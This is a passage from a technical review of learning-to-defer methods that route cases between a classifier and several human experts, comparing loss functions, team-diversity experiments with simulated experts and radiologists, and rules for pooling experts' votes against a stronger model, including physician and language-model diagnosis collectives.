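The two multipliers control how independently the classifier learns. If α₁ is zero, it learns only as a member of the committee. This can be slow, because an untrained classifier answers almost at random and soon loses weight on the committee. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving it a head start by increasing α₂ from zero during training. They warn that if the head start is too long, the classifier will learn the whole range of cases instead of those where the team needs it.

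This loss pushes the classifier less strongly to specialise. With the weights from the worked step and a positive case, s is 0.46 when expert 1 is right and 0.06 when both experts are wrong. When both are wrong, the team's probability for the true class falls only from 0.48 to 0.29, and the team's loss pushes the classifier 1.4 times as hard instead of 7.7 times.

The weights can vary from case to case, so the framework could in principle give the most weight to a different expert for each kind of case. In Hemmer and colleagues' tests, however, it relied on the expert who was best overall. Keswani and colleagues had already warned that when one expert is more accurate than the others, training may give that expert a larger weight on every case.

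This is partly because, on any one case, the loss gives every correct expert the same gain relative to every incorrect one. Suppose expert A is right on 90 of 100 cases and expert B is right on 85, including all ten that A misses. B gains on 85 cases, but A is also right on 75 of those, so only ten of B's gains come from cases where the team needs B. Unless the features clearly distinguish those ten cases from the rest, A will end up with the larger weight on every case.

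Separate weights also don't have to sum to 1, as softmax weights do, so the weights for A and B can both approach 1. This does little harm in a committee that adds up votes. But Hemmer and colleagues gave each case to the single member with the highest weight, so a slight difference in general accuracy can decide which member gets every case.

The framework doesn't always behave this way. In a simulation by Keswani and colleagues, each of two experts was perfect on one cluster of cases and guessed on the rest, and the committee learned to follow the right member in each cluster. Those experts' strengths differed much more than in Hemmer and colleagues' image test, where two equally accurate experts differed on at most 20 of 100 kinds of image. As a partial remedy, Keswani and colleagues also propose leaving out each expert's answers at random during training so that the team doesn't come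 to depend on one person.

### Losses that lead to the best routing rule

In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) show that training should arrive at a rule that gives each case to the classifier or the expert most likely to be right, given the case's features. The classifier's chance of being right is its probability for its most likely class. A loss is consistent if minimising it always leads to this rule, provided that the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

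Hemmer and colleagues' loss is not consistent, meaning that minimizing it does not always give the most accurate team. Suppose two classes are equally likely given the features, so the best classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. One expert, who has other information, is right 70% of the time and should get every case. If the expert's weight is w, the team's probability for the true class is w + (1 − w)/2 when the expert is right and (1 − w)/2 when the expert is wrong. The average loss is lowest at w = 0.4. The classifier then has the larger weight, 0.6, and gets every case, although it is right only half the time. For an expert with accuracy p, the loss is lowest at w = 2p − 1, so the expert gets the cases only if p is above 75%.

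The loss makes the team's blended probability accurate. Here, the blend gives the expert's answer a probability of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, exactly its chance of being correct. But a blend can be accurate even if the best member doesn't have the largest weight. Verma and colleagues also offer a proof of inconsistency, but it has a gap because the mix of cases changes as the loss approaches its minimum, whereas their definition keeps the mix fixed. The coin-toss example supports their conclusion without this problem. The flaw in the loss should matter most for experts of middling accuracy, since an expert who is nearly always right on some kind of case gets a large weight anyway.

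Verma and colleagues' first replacement puts the classes and the experts into one softmax, so that "class 1", "class 2" and "ask expert 1" compete for shares of a single total. The loss is

−log(share of the true class) − Σ log(share of expert j), summed over the experts who are right.

At the minimum of the training loss, each option's share is proportional to its chance of being right. In the coin-toss example, the chances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the shares are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41, and the expert gets the case because it has the largest share.

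The expert's chance of being right can be calculated by dividing their share by 1 minus the total of all the experts' shares, here 0.41 / 0.59 = 0.7. In practice this estimate can be badly wrong. If the network gives the expert a share of 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%. An error in one expert's share also affects the estimates for the others. If two experts are each right 70% of the time, the correct share for each is 0.29. If the network mistakenly gives expert 1 a share of 0.35, the estimate for expert 2 rises from 70% to 81%, although expert 2's own share is correct.

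Their second replacement, called one-vs-all, makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class and each expert. If gⱼ is the network's score for expert j, the estimated chance that expert j is right is 1 / (1 + exp(−gⱼ)), which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the other experts' scores. Verma and colleagues tested this with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As the other three became more accurate, the softmax version's estimate for the guesser mostly got worse, while the one-vs-all estimate stayed close to the truth. But better estimates did not always lead to better routing. In another simulation, with 20 identical experts, the softmax version had less accurate estimates but a more accurate team.

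### Models with limited capacity and teams with many experts

Consistency is a guarantee about models that can represent any rule, which no real network can. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) adds a requirement for limited types of model, such as linear ones. If a type includes a rule that makes no errors, minimising the loss over models of that type should find such a rule. Verma and colleagues' losses can fail to meet this requirement. Their softmax loss stays well above zero even when the routing is perfect, because it has a term for the true class and one for every correct expert, not only for the member who answers. A limited model may reduce those other terms in ways that make the routing worse.

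The simplest loss that Mao and colleagues propose looks complicated, but when the only cost of choosing a member is the risk of a wrong answer, it reduces to

1 − (share of the true class + shares of all the experts who are right).

This is the error rate of a system that picks an option at random, with the shares as probabilities. Spreading the shares brings no benefit, so in the coin-toss example the loss is lowest when the expert has the entire share. Hemmer and colleagues' loss is minus the logarithm of nearly the same sum, and the logarithm makes spreading the shares worthwhile.

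Without the logarithm, however, training is slow to correct bad mistakes, even when every expert is wrong and the classifier most needs to learn the right answer. If the true class has a share of 0.01 in such a case, the gradient on its score is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 with the logarithm.

Models trained with Mao and colleagues' losses came close to 100% accuracy on artificial data for which a perfect linear rule existed, and models trained with older losses did not. The methods were about equally accurate on four standard image collections, but they could differ greatly in how often they used the experts. On photographs of house numbers, the model trained with the new loss sent 73% of images to simulated experts, while models trained with two older losses sent 35% and 21%, and all three teams were right about 96% of the time. A loss that counts only errors doesn't distinguish between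 these solutions, so saving experts' time requires adding a penalty for consulting them.

Mao and colleagues also cover teams that already have a finished model and train only the allocation system. Their guarantees are general for teams of two, but for larger teams they rest on the assumption that at most one member is right on any case. Competent members rarely meet this condition. In the invented table of 100 cases that two experts and a model labelled, for example, at least two of the three were right on 85.

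Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can leave the classifier poorly trained, and they trace this to the difficulty of learning which expert to trust. With the softmax loss, for example, if nine experts are right on a case, the loss is lowest when the true class gets only 10% of the probability, because it splits the total equally with the nine experts. Liu and colleagues instead pick one confident and correct expert during training, which makes the problem resemble one with a single expert.

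*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) separates the two tasks completely, estimating class probabilities in one part of the loss and each expert's accuracy in another. It proves a limit on how much accuracy routing can lose when these estimates are imperfect. With more than a few experts, that limit grows with the square root of their number, unless the loss gives more weight to the experts' part.

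### Routing and pooling in one system

Choosing a single member wastes information when two members together would know more than either alone. If the experts' time is cheap, Verma and colleagues consult several. Their method takes a vote among all the experts whose estimated chance of being right passes a cut-off. It sets the cut-off on separate cases so that it leaves out few experts who would have been right. The number of experts can vary from case to case. This protects specialists, because a fixed committee of five can outvote the only two experts who know the answer.

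Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, train a system to choose between routing and pooling. For M experts it has 2M + 1 options: the classifier alone, any one expert alone, or the classifier together with any one expert. Ten experts give 21 options, whereas allowing every committee would give 2,047. But the system never pools two experts, so it can't average out noise across experts.

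When the system pairs the classifier with an expert, a third network combines their answers. It takes the classifier's probabilities, the expert's answer and the expert's identity, and it learns from past cases how that expert and the classifier behave together. In the paper's illustration, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 65%, and the combined probability is 89% after one expert answers.

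The loss for a case is Σ gₒℓₒ, where gₒ is the weight of option o and ℓₒ is its cross-entropy. This scores each option separately, so an accurate option can't mask another's errors. But an expert who is wrong gives the true class a probability of zero, which makes the cross-entropy infinite, so the loss needs a cap. The choice of cap affects the routing. If the cap treats a wrong answer as giving the true class a 1% probability, an expert who is right 80% of the time has an average loss of about 0.93. A classifier that is right 70% of the time, and assigns 70% probability to its predictions, has a loss of 0.61 and would get the case despite being less accurate.

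Without a further constraint, the system would consult a person on almost every case. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the penalty

β × [max(0, ε − average weight of the classifier alone)]²,

where ε is the share of cases that the classifier should handle alone and β generally grows during training. The penalty is zero once the classifier's average weight reaches the target. In tests on two image collections, removing either the expert-only options or the paired options lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, averaged over different targets. Routing and pooling each contributed something that the other could not replace, though not very much.

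### The cost of specialisation

Not all of these methods produce a specialist. In the one-vs-all loss, the terms that train the classifier contain nothing about the experts, so the classifier learns to be right on every kind of case, and the routing determines which cases it receives. Specialisation matters when the model can't do well on every kind of case. A sufficiently flexible model with ample data loses no accuracy without it, since the best classifier overall is also the best one on the cases it receives.

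Mozannar and Sontag made this argument for a single expert, using an example with two groups. The expert handles the larger group well, so a classifier of limited capacity should concentrate on the smaller one. Keswani and colleagues also use a simulation with clusters to support joint training, but it is less convincing. Their separately trained classifier was right on about 67% of cases. They attribute this to the classifier being accurate on one of the three clusters and guessing on the other two. The two experts covered those two clusters perfectly, so good routing could have made a perfect team without retraining the classifier.

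An invented example shows the benefit and the drawback of specialising. Group A has 70 cases and group B has 30. A small classifier can learn to be right on 90% of one group, but it then guesses on the other. With ordinary training, it learns group A because that group is larger. With joint training, it learns group B because the original expert is right on 95% of group A but only 60% of group B. A second expert, who later replaces the first, has the opposite strengths. In each team, the allocation system sends each group to the expert or the classifier, whichever is more accurate on that group.

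| Correct out of 100 | Classifier that learned group A | Classifier that learned group B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78 | 62 |
| With the original expert | 84.5 | 93.5 |
| With the replacement | 91.5 | 70.5 |

The specialised classifier is 16 points less accurate alone than the ordinary one, but it adds nine points to the original expert's 84.5% accuracy, while the ordinary classifier adds nothing. If the expert is replaced by one who is 70.5% accurate alone, the ordinary classifier helps but the specialised one can't, even with perfect routing.

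The trained part of Hemmer and colleagues' X-ray classifier was small, with one hidden layer of 30 units on top of a larger network that they did not retrain. A model with more trainable capacity might have learned both the radiologists' cases and its own, and would then have gained less from specialising.

Staff changes also affect the allocation system, because each of its scores is tied to a particular expert. Keswani and colleagues suggest dividing the cases into recognisable areas of expertise and training the system on experts who each cover one area, so that a newcomer can take over the matching area without the system being retrained. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) defines a loss that leaves out the scores of unavailable experts. Experts who stay can change too, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes each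 expert's abilities remain constant. A team with high turnover can keep a general classifier and retrain only the allocation system, but it then loses whatever a specialised classifier would have added.

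## How much more accurate do teams become as their experts differ more?

Two experts who miss the same cases can't cover for each other, however good the allocation system is. In 2022, Hemmer and colleagues tested how much teams gain when their experts miss different cases. They made two simulated experts increasingly different while holding each one's accuracy constant, and measured the team's accuracy with and without a classifier. They also tested four pairs of real radiologists and found far smaller gains.

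### Two simulated experts with the same accuracy

The controlled test used CIFAR-100, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs. Its 100 subclasses, such as "oak" and "willow", form 20 superclasses, such as "trees", and the task was to name each photograph's superclass. Each simulated expert was always right on 90 subclasses and picked a superclass at random for the other ten, so each was right on about 90 + 10/20 = 90.5% of photographs.

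Expert 1 always mastered the first 90 subclasses in alphabetical order. Expert 2 mastered subclasses 1 to 90 in the first run, 2 to 91 in the second, and so on up to 11 to 100. Let d be the number of subclasses that exactly one expert masters, which rose from 0 to 20. Together the experts cover 90 + d/2 subclasses, and both guess on the other 10 − d/2. If the allocation system always found an expert who had mastered the subclass, the experts alone would reach an accuracy, in per cent, of

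(90 + d/2) + (10 − d/2)/20 = 90.5 + 0.475d.

A perfect classifier could then add at most 9.5 − 0.475d points. The error correlations in the table assume that the experts guess independently.

| Subclasses only one expert masters | Subclasses neither masters | Error correlation | Best routing between the experts | Most a classifier could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.94 | 90.5% | 9.5 points |
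| 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 92.4% | 7.6 points |
| 8 | 6 | 0.52 | 94.3% | 5.7 points |
| 12 | 4 | 0.31 | 96.2% | 3.8 points |
| 16 | 2 | 0.10 | 98.1% | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 0 | −0.10 | 100% | 0 points |

The measured results moved in the same directions. As the experts diverged, the team became more accurate and the classifier contributed less. Adding the classifier improved the team's accuracy by 2.40% on average across all runs. Hemmer and colleagues' percentages must be relative, because in another test they report a gain of 30.75% over experts who are right about 71% of the time, and a gain of 30.75 percentage points would put the team above 100%. The classifier therefore added a little over two points, slightly less than half of the 4.75 points available on average.

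The classifier was a small network on top of an older image model, and alone was right on only about 74% of photographs. A current image model would recognise most of these photographs without help, so the size of the gain is specific to this early test. The arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on the classifier.

The joint framework of Keswani and colleagues relied on one expert, and its accuracy stayed near that expert's while greater diversity among the experts raised the best achievable accuracy by almost ten points.

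### Larger teams

Hemmer and colleagues also varied the number of experts. In one test, teams of two to ten experts classified the same photographs, and each expert had mastered about 70 randomly chosen subclasses. A team of two such experts has no expert for about 9% of the subclasses, a team of three for 2.7%, and a team of five for only 0.24%, so the classifier had almost nothing left to cover in all but the smallest teams.

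In the other test, two to twenty simulated experts judged whether tweets were hateful or offensive. The experts differed in their accuracy on tweets in African-American English and in their accuracy on other tweets. Within each group of tweets, their errors were random.

We can work out from the published comparisons how much of the gain came from routing between experts and how much the classifier added. The two tests give nearly opposite results.

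| Simulated experts | Best expert to team of experts | Further gain from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 2 to 10 experts | about 18.6% | 0.98% |
| Tweets, 2 to 20 experts | about 0.9% | 6.96% |

On the photographs, the experts had different specialisms, and routing photographs between them produced nearly all of the gain. On the tweets, the best an allocation system could do was send each dialect to the expert who was strongest on it, which was barely more accurate than using the single best expert. Each expert was right at least 60% of the time on both dialects, so neither dialect was left uncovered. The classifier therefore more likely handled the tweets that were easy for it to classify and left the doubtful ones to a good expert, although Hemmer and colleagues conclude that it learned the areas the experts did not cover.

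Both tests mix diversity with quality, because a larger team is more likely to include an excellent expert. In the tweet test, most experts' accuracy outside African-American English was a random number between 60% and 100%. Such an expert is 80% accurate on average, but the best of the 15 such experts in a team of 20 is 97.5% accurate on average. Accuracy would therefore improve substantially with team size even if every expert had the same weaknesses.

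Imperfect routing lowered the teams' accuracy in the photograph test. They were right about 93% of the time on average (calculated from the reported comparisons), whereas perfect routing between the experts would have averaged about 98%. The allocation system evidently often failed to identify a photograph's subclass.

### Four pairs of radiologists

In the test with real experts, radiologists decided whether chest X-rays showed airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. Hemmer and colleagues found four pairs of radiologists who had both labelled more than 800 of the same images, but no third radiologist shared enough images with a pair to join it. The table identifies the radiologists by number. The weaker radiologist's accuracy is calculated from the reported accuracy of choosing between the two at random.

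| Pair | Better radiologist | Weaker radiologist | Classifier alone | Routing between the two | Team with classifier | Gain over the better radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 and 117 | 95.34% | about 84% | 83.13% | 95.34% | 95.45% | 0.11 points |
| 357 and 121 | 91.01% | about 87% | 84.70% | 91.08% | 91.72% | 0.71 points |
| 249 and 124 | 88.84% | about 88% | 84.59% | 88.33% | 90.36% | 1.52 points |
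| 249 and 296 | 91.31% | about 83% | 83.63% | 91.29% | 91.51% | 0.20 points |

All four teams narrowly achieved complementarity. A gain of 0.11 percentage points means about one more X-ray classified correctly in every 900. The reported standard errors, between 0.06 and 0.15 points, come from repeating the training and data splits, so they don't measure how much the results would change with other patients. Keswani and colleagues' framework scored below the better radiologist in every pair.

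Routing between the radiologists did not noticeably improve accuracy for any pair and lowered it by half a point for one. All of the improvement came from the classifier, even though it was 4 to 12 points less accurate than the better radiologist. These results are therefore evidence that a weaker model can help a pair of experts, but not that the differences between the experts helped.

The gain was largest for the pair whose members were almost equally accurate, and smallest for the pair with the widest gap in accuracy. Kurvers and colleagues saw the same pattern when they pooled readings of lower-back images. Four pairs that share some members are not enough to establish the pattern here, but we would expect it because a much stronger radiologist is usually the right choice on any kind of image. That leaves few cases worth moving to a colleague.

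The first pair shows that a team may gain little accuracy even when its classifier can cover for a real weakness in the expert. Radiologist 357 was right on only 31.9% of the X-rays that went to the classifier, but on almost 99% of the others. Since the radiologist's overall accuracy was 95.34%, the classifier must have received about 5% of the images, and these contained most of the radiologist's errors.

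Moving those images should have added about three points. The system lost most of that gain by sending other images to radiologist 117, who was less accurate on them than radiologist 357. The published averages aren't fully consistent, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that routing was the main problem, since the classifier had learned what this radiologist got wrong.

### Why simulated experts gain more

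The simulated experts' strengths and weaknesses were much more sharply divided than a real person's. Expert 1 never missed an oak, maple, palm or pine, but guessed among 20 superclasses when shown a willow, because "willow" comes late in the alphabet. Real experts' knowledge carries over to similar cases, so their accuracy falls gradually outside their specialism and usually stays above chance.

The simulated specialisms also followed categories that a computer could learn to recognise. In *Learning to Collaborate*, Jie (2025) simulated one expert who recognised the six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, a sister collection with ten classes, and another who recognised its four kinds of vehicle. A team that gave each expert a fixed weight was right 81.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 93.1% when the weights depended on the photograph, and to 97.8% when the system could also adjust how it analysed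 photographs. The experts were the same in all three versions, so the 16-point gain came entirely from telling animals from vehicles. An X-ray may not contain an equally clear sign of which radiologist will misread it.

Real teams also have far fewer examples to learn from. The CIFAR-100 systems were trained on 40,000 photographs with both experts' answers. If two radiologists had read the same 850 X-rays, about 600 would be available for training. A radiologist who is right 91% of the time would make only about 50 errors on those 600, which is very little evidence of whether the errors follow a pattern.

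Real people's accuracy can also change while they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* examined 2,571 online workers who labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and found 18 whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of a session. Those 18 are under 1% of the workers, and some of them had failed attention checks, so fatigue is probably a minor factor in that dataset. It could matter more in longer and harder work.

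### Newer tests with several experts

Zhang and colleagues tested their system on simulated and real experts. The system can use one expert's answer alone or combine it with the classifier's. The researchers varied the share of cases the classifier had to handle alone from 0% to 100% and averaged the accuracy over that range. The table compares this average with the best competing method's.

| Cases | Experts | Zhang and colleagues | Best competitor | Lead |
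|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3 simulated | 88.9% | 81.2% | 7.7 points |
| Skin lesions | 2 simulated | 91.5% | 90.2% | 1.3 points |
| Galaxies | 2 simulated | 93.6% | 92.7% | 0.9 points |
| Mouse bone | 8 real | 85.3% | 82.5% | 2.8 points |
| Chest X-rays | 3 real | 91.5% | 90.1% | 1.4 points |
| Colon tissue | 2 real | 84.8% | 83.0% | 1.8 points |
| Colon tissue | 3 real | 88.9% | 87.9% | 1.0 point |

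The large lead on CIFAR-100 has more to do with how strongly those experts differ than with their being simulated. Each was always right on a different third of the superclasses and wrong half the time on the rest, so perfect routing would raise accuracy from 67% for one expert to 100%. The simulated experts for skin lesions and galaxies had opposite strengths, each being right 95% of the time on one kind of case and 85% on the other. Perfect routing would raise their accuracy only from about 90% to 95%, and the lead on those tasks was no larger than with real experts.

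These averages can't show complementarity, because they include settings in which the classifier handles nearly every case. Even a good team's average can therefore fall below its best expert's accuracy. One of the three colon pathologists, for example, was 99% accurate, ten percentage points above the team's average.

On the real datasets, Zhang and colleagues tested against the experts' majority vote, so the 99% means only that two colleagues almost never outvoted this pathologist. The three chest X-ray "experts" are evidently composites as well. They supply labels for every image, but 22 radiologists had shared that work, and no three of them had labeled enough of the same images for Hemmer and colleagues' test.

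Zhang and colleagues also increased the number of simulated experts on CIFAR-100 from two to 50. Accuracy rose sharply with the third expert and then levelled off. The first two experts had mastered two-thirds of the superclasses between them and the third had mastered the rest, so the other 47 added no new knowledge.

Liu and colleagues ran a test with identifiable people, using the mouse-bone collection. The experts were the eight of its 79 annotators who had labelled all 7,240 microscope images by the direction of the collagen fibres. Liu and colleagues compared the standard softmax loss with their own version, which credits only one correct expert per case.

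| Number of experts | Team accuracy, standard loss | Team accuracy, new loss | Cases the classifier handles, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 69% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 68% |
| 6 | 84.0% | 85.0% | 62% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 61% |

Adding six experts made the team less accurate with the standard loss, but raised its accuracy by 1.9 points with the new loss, or about 29 of the 1,543 test images. The most accurate version, which used separate yes-or-no predictions for each expert, reached 87.0% with all eight experts. One of the annotators was right on 86.3% of the same images, so the team's advantage over its best member was at most 0.7 points. The eight annotators were all about equally accurate, so the results don't show how a team of real experts with clearly different training would do.

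Liu and colleagues found the same reversal with simulated dog experts on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each expert was right on 88% of photographs of five breeds and 75% of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Going from four to 20 experts adds 80 specialist breeds, for which the best available expert's accuracy rises from 75% to 88%. This could improve overall accuracy by about 1 point (80/1,000 × 13). Accuracy rose by 0.8 points with the new loss but fell by 5.3 with the standard loss, because the additional experts interfered with the classifier's training. A fall in accuracy after experts join a team can therefore be caused by the training method rather than the experts.

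Several studies use CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from about 50 people for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, one older training method's accuracy fell from 89.0% with five annotators to 47.0% with 20, while the paper's own method stayed stable and was the most accurate at every team size. But each worker labelled only about 200 photographs, so CIFAR-10H can't provide a fixed team whose members have all labelled every photograph. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* merged the workers into three groups, which would have largely removed any individual specialisms, and added noise. The resulting three "experts" had accuracies of 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2%.

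### Several experts and a shortlist

In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use the model to narrow the experts' choices instead of answering for them. The model produces a conformal prediction set, a shortlist of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. A label goes on the shortlist for a new photograph if the model gives it a probability at or above a cut-off. The system sets this cut-off using the probabilities that the model gave the correct labels of a set of calibration photographs. With 1,000 calibration photographs and a 99.9% target for including the correct label, the cut-off is the lowest of these probabilities. With one of the classifiers, the shortlist held just under four of the ten labels on average.

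The system then chooses which experts to consult:

1. Every expert gives a first answer without seeing the shortlist.
2. The system looks up how often each expert gives that answer for each possible true label, counting only labels on the shortlist.
3. It picks the shortlisted label that best fits the first answers as a provisional label.
4. It keeps the experts who would give their first answer more than half the time if the provisional label were true.
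5. These experts choose again from the shortlist, and their majority vote decides.

On CIFAR-10H, a single expert was right about 95.2% of the time. Paat and Shen tried teams of five with each of three classifiers.

| Classifier | Classifier alone | One expert with a shortlist | Five experts, Paat and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 96.3% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| ResNet | 92.7% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
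| PreResNet | 94.4% | 97.1% | 98.1% |

The teams were 2.2 to 3.2 points more accurate than their best member, a larger gain than any pair of radiologists achieved. Having five experts instead of one accounts for 0.8 to 1.9 points of the accuracy. The method also beat simple majority voting with a shortlist, and did so again on the distorted photographs that Steyvers and colleagues collected.

However, Paat and Shen simulated the experts' choices from shortlists in these tests, using tables of how often people confuse each pair of classes, and assumed that the experts' errors were independent. A blurred photograph misleads many people at once, so the gain from five real experts would probably be smaller. The method also needs a first answer from every expert on every case, so choosing a subset of experts doesn't save much of their time.

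### How much is left for the model

Diversity limits what a model can add to the selection ceiling. If two experts each have an error rate of e and their error correlation is φ, both are wrong on a share of cases equal to

e² + φe(1 − e).

The model can raise the team's accuracy ceiling only on cases that both experts get wrong. For two experts who are each right 90% of the time, these make up 5.5% of cases if the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5, but only 1% if their errors are independent. The more diverse pair therefore starts with a higher ceiling, and the model can raise it less.

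The classifier's contribution to actual accuracy shrinks in the same way only if the allocation system can identify which expert to trust. The system did this fairly well with the simulated photograph experts, and the classifier became almost unnecessary in larger teams. It could not do so with the radiologists, so the team didn't benefit from their differences and the classifier provided all of the small gain.

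The mouse-bone results lie between these extremes. As the number of experts rose from two to eight, the team became more accurate and the classifier's share of the cases fell from 69% to 61%.

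## Do several experts still help when the model beats each of them?

Several experts can improve on a model that is more accurate than each of them, if the team overrules the model only when enough of them disagree with it. A much stronger model is usually right when one expert disagrees with it, but probably wrong when several experts independently agree on another answer. The number of experts needed depends mainly on the model's accuracy and on how often the experts make the same mistakes.

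### When to overrule the model

Suppose each case has two possible answers, the model is right 90% of the time, each expert is right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. Under the odds rule for pooling votes, the team should overrule the model only when the combined odds of the experts who oppose it exceed the model's odds of 9 to 1.

One expert's odds of being right are 2.33, far below the model's 9, and two experts who agree have combined odds of only 5.4. Three have combined odds of 12.7, so the team should side with them if they all oppose the model. All three are right and the model is wrong in 0.1 × 0.7³ = 3.43% of cases, while all three are wrong and the model is right in 0.9 × 0.3³ = 2.43%. Siding with the three experts in these cases therefore raises accuracy by one point, to 91.0%.

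In a larger group, each expert who supports the model cancels out one who opposes it, so the opponents must outnumber the supporters by at least three. With five experts, the team should overrule the model when at least four oppose it, which brings accuracy to about 92.5%. If the model is right 95% of the time, its odds of being right are 19 to 1, and the opponents must outnumber the supporters by at least four. A group of four experts would have to oppose the model unanimously to overrule it, and would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points.

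| Experts, each right 70% of the time | Experts' majority vote | With a 90% model | With a 95% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 91.0% | 95% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 92.5% | 95.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 95.0% | 96.9% |

This is the same as a weighted vote in which each member's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right. The 90% model counts as much as 2.6 experts, and the 95% model counts as much as 3.5.

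### How shared errors erase the gain

The gain from three experts is so small that a slight correlation between their errors removes it. Suppose all three experts repeat the same textbook's recommendation in a fraction c of cases, and the textbook is also right 70% of the time. They judge the other cases independently. Each expert is still right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is c.

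On the textbook cases, three matching answers give no more information than one expert's answer, but the team still overrules the model. It corrects the model on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of these cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, a net loss of 20 points. The overall gain is therefore (1 − c) − 20c = 1 − 21c points, which reaches zero when the error correlation c is 0.048. With five experts and the same kind of copying, the gain reaches zero at a correlation of 0.11.

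People's errors can easily overlap this much. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes in simulated committees were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if members' errors had been independent. A team with records of past cases can check how often its experts were right when they all opposed the model. If they were right too rarely, the team can stop overruling the model and keep the model's 90% accuracy.

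Errors that the experts share with the model are harmful too. Suppose the three experts judge independently, but each is right on only half of the cases that the model gets wrong and on 72% of the others, which still averages 70%. Overruling the model when all three oppose it now lowers accuracy to 89.3%. Each expert would have to be right on about 60% of the model's errors for overruling to break even.

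### Why agreement means more when there are many possible answers

Agreement between two experts is much stronger evidence that they are right when a question has many possible answers, because two experts who are both wrong will then usually give different answers. If there are only two possible answers, they will always give the same wrong one.

Suppose there are 11 possible diagnoses and each member's errors are spread evenly across the ten wrong ones. Two experts who are each right 70% of the time agree on a wrong diagnosis in only 0.3 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.9% of cases, compared with 9% when there are two options. If the team overrules the model, which is right 90% of the time, whenever both experts agree on a different diagnosis, it gains 0.1 × 0.7² = 4.9 points and loses 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8 points, for an accuracy of 94.1%. With two options, the same rule would lower accuracy to 86.8%. Real diagnostic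 errors are less evenly spread, because some diseases are much easier to confuse than others, so the benefit should be smaller.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' and language models' answers to this kind of open-ended problem. They used 2,133 vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals submit and solve cases. The 3,669 physicians, 59% of them residents still in training, had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list.

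The researchers gave the same vignettes to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, and asked each model for its five most probable diagnoses. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

To combine the lists, a program first had to identify answers that named the same disease in different words. It matched each answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that lists synonyms for each concept. Matching by wording worked for 84% of the physicians' answers and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the program used a language-processing model to find the entry closest in meaning. The two methods agreed on 99.4% of the answers that could be matched by wording.

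Each diagnosis then earned points from every list that included it, equal to the weight of the member who made the list divided by the diagnosis's position on it. Suppose a model with a weight of 2 puts bronchitis first and pneumonia third. Two physicians each have a weight of 1. One puts pneumonia first, the other puts it second, and neither lists bronchitis. Pneumonia gets 2/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.17 points and bronchitis gets 2, so the physicians narrowly overrule the model.

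The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. When they scored answers as right or wrong, a member who got a training case right gained weight equal to the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of four, a member gained 0.75 for being the only one who was right and nothing if everyone was right. This rewards members for being right when others are wrong. However, all physicians shared a single weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases. The method therefore benefits from differences between physicians but does not account for what each of them is good at.

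### What the physicians added

Larger groups of physicians were more accurate, although each additional physician helped less than the one before. Adding a language model improved groups of every size tested, from one physician to five. Groups also did better when one of the two best models replaced a physician.

The physicians helped the models too. Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding more physicians improved the models further. The strongest model gained the least.

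The table shows how often each list of up to five diagnoses included the correct one. The last two rows, calculated from the published overlaps, show how often at least one of two lists included it.

| Who listed the correct diagnosis | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| One physician | 51% |
| Five physicians, pooled | 78% |
| Weakest model | 46% |
| Strongest model | 66% |
| One physician or the strongest model | about 76% |
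| Five pooled physicians or the strongest model | about 85% |

When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and usually ranked it first. Groups of five physicians named it in 55% to 65% of these cases. When the five physicians missed the correct diagnosis, the models named it in only 17% to 32% of cases.

The errors also differed enough for pooling to work. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. Correct diagnoses therefore received points from several lists, while wrong ones tended to receive points from only one or two.

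This is good evidence that several experts can improve a model that is better than the average expert. It is weaker evidence that they can improve a model that is better than the whole group, because the five pooled physicians listed the correct diagnosis more often than the strongest model did. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over very rare or very ordinary ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvements as an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

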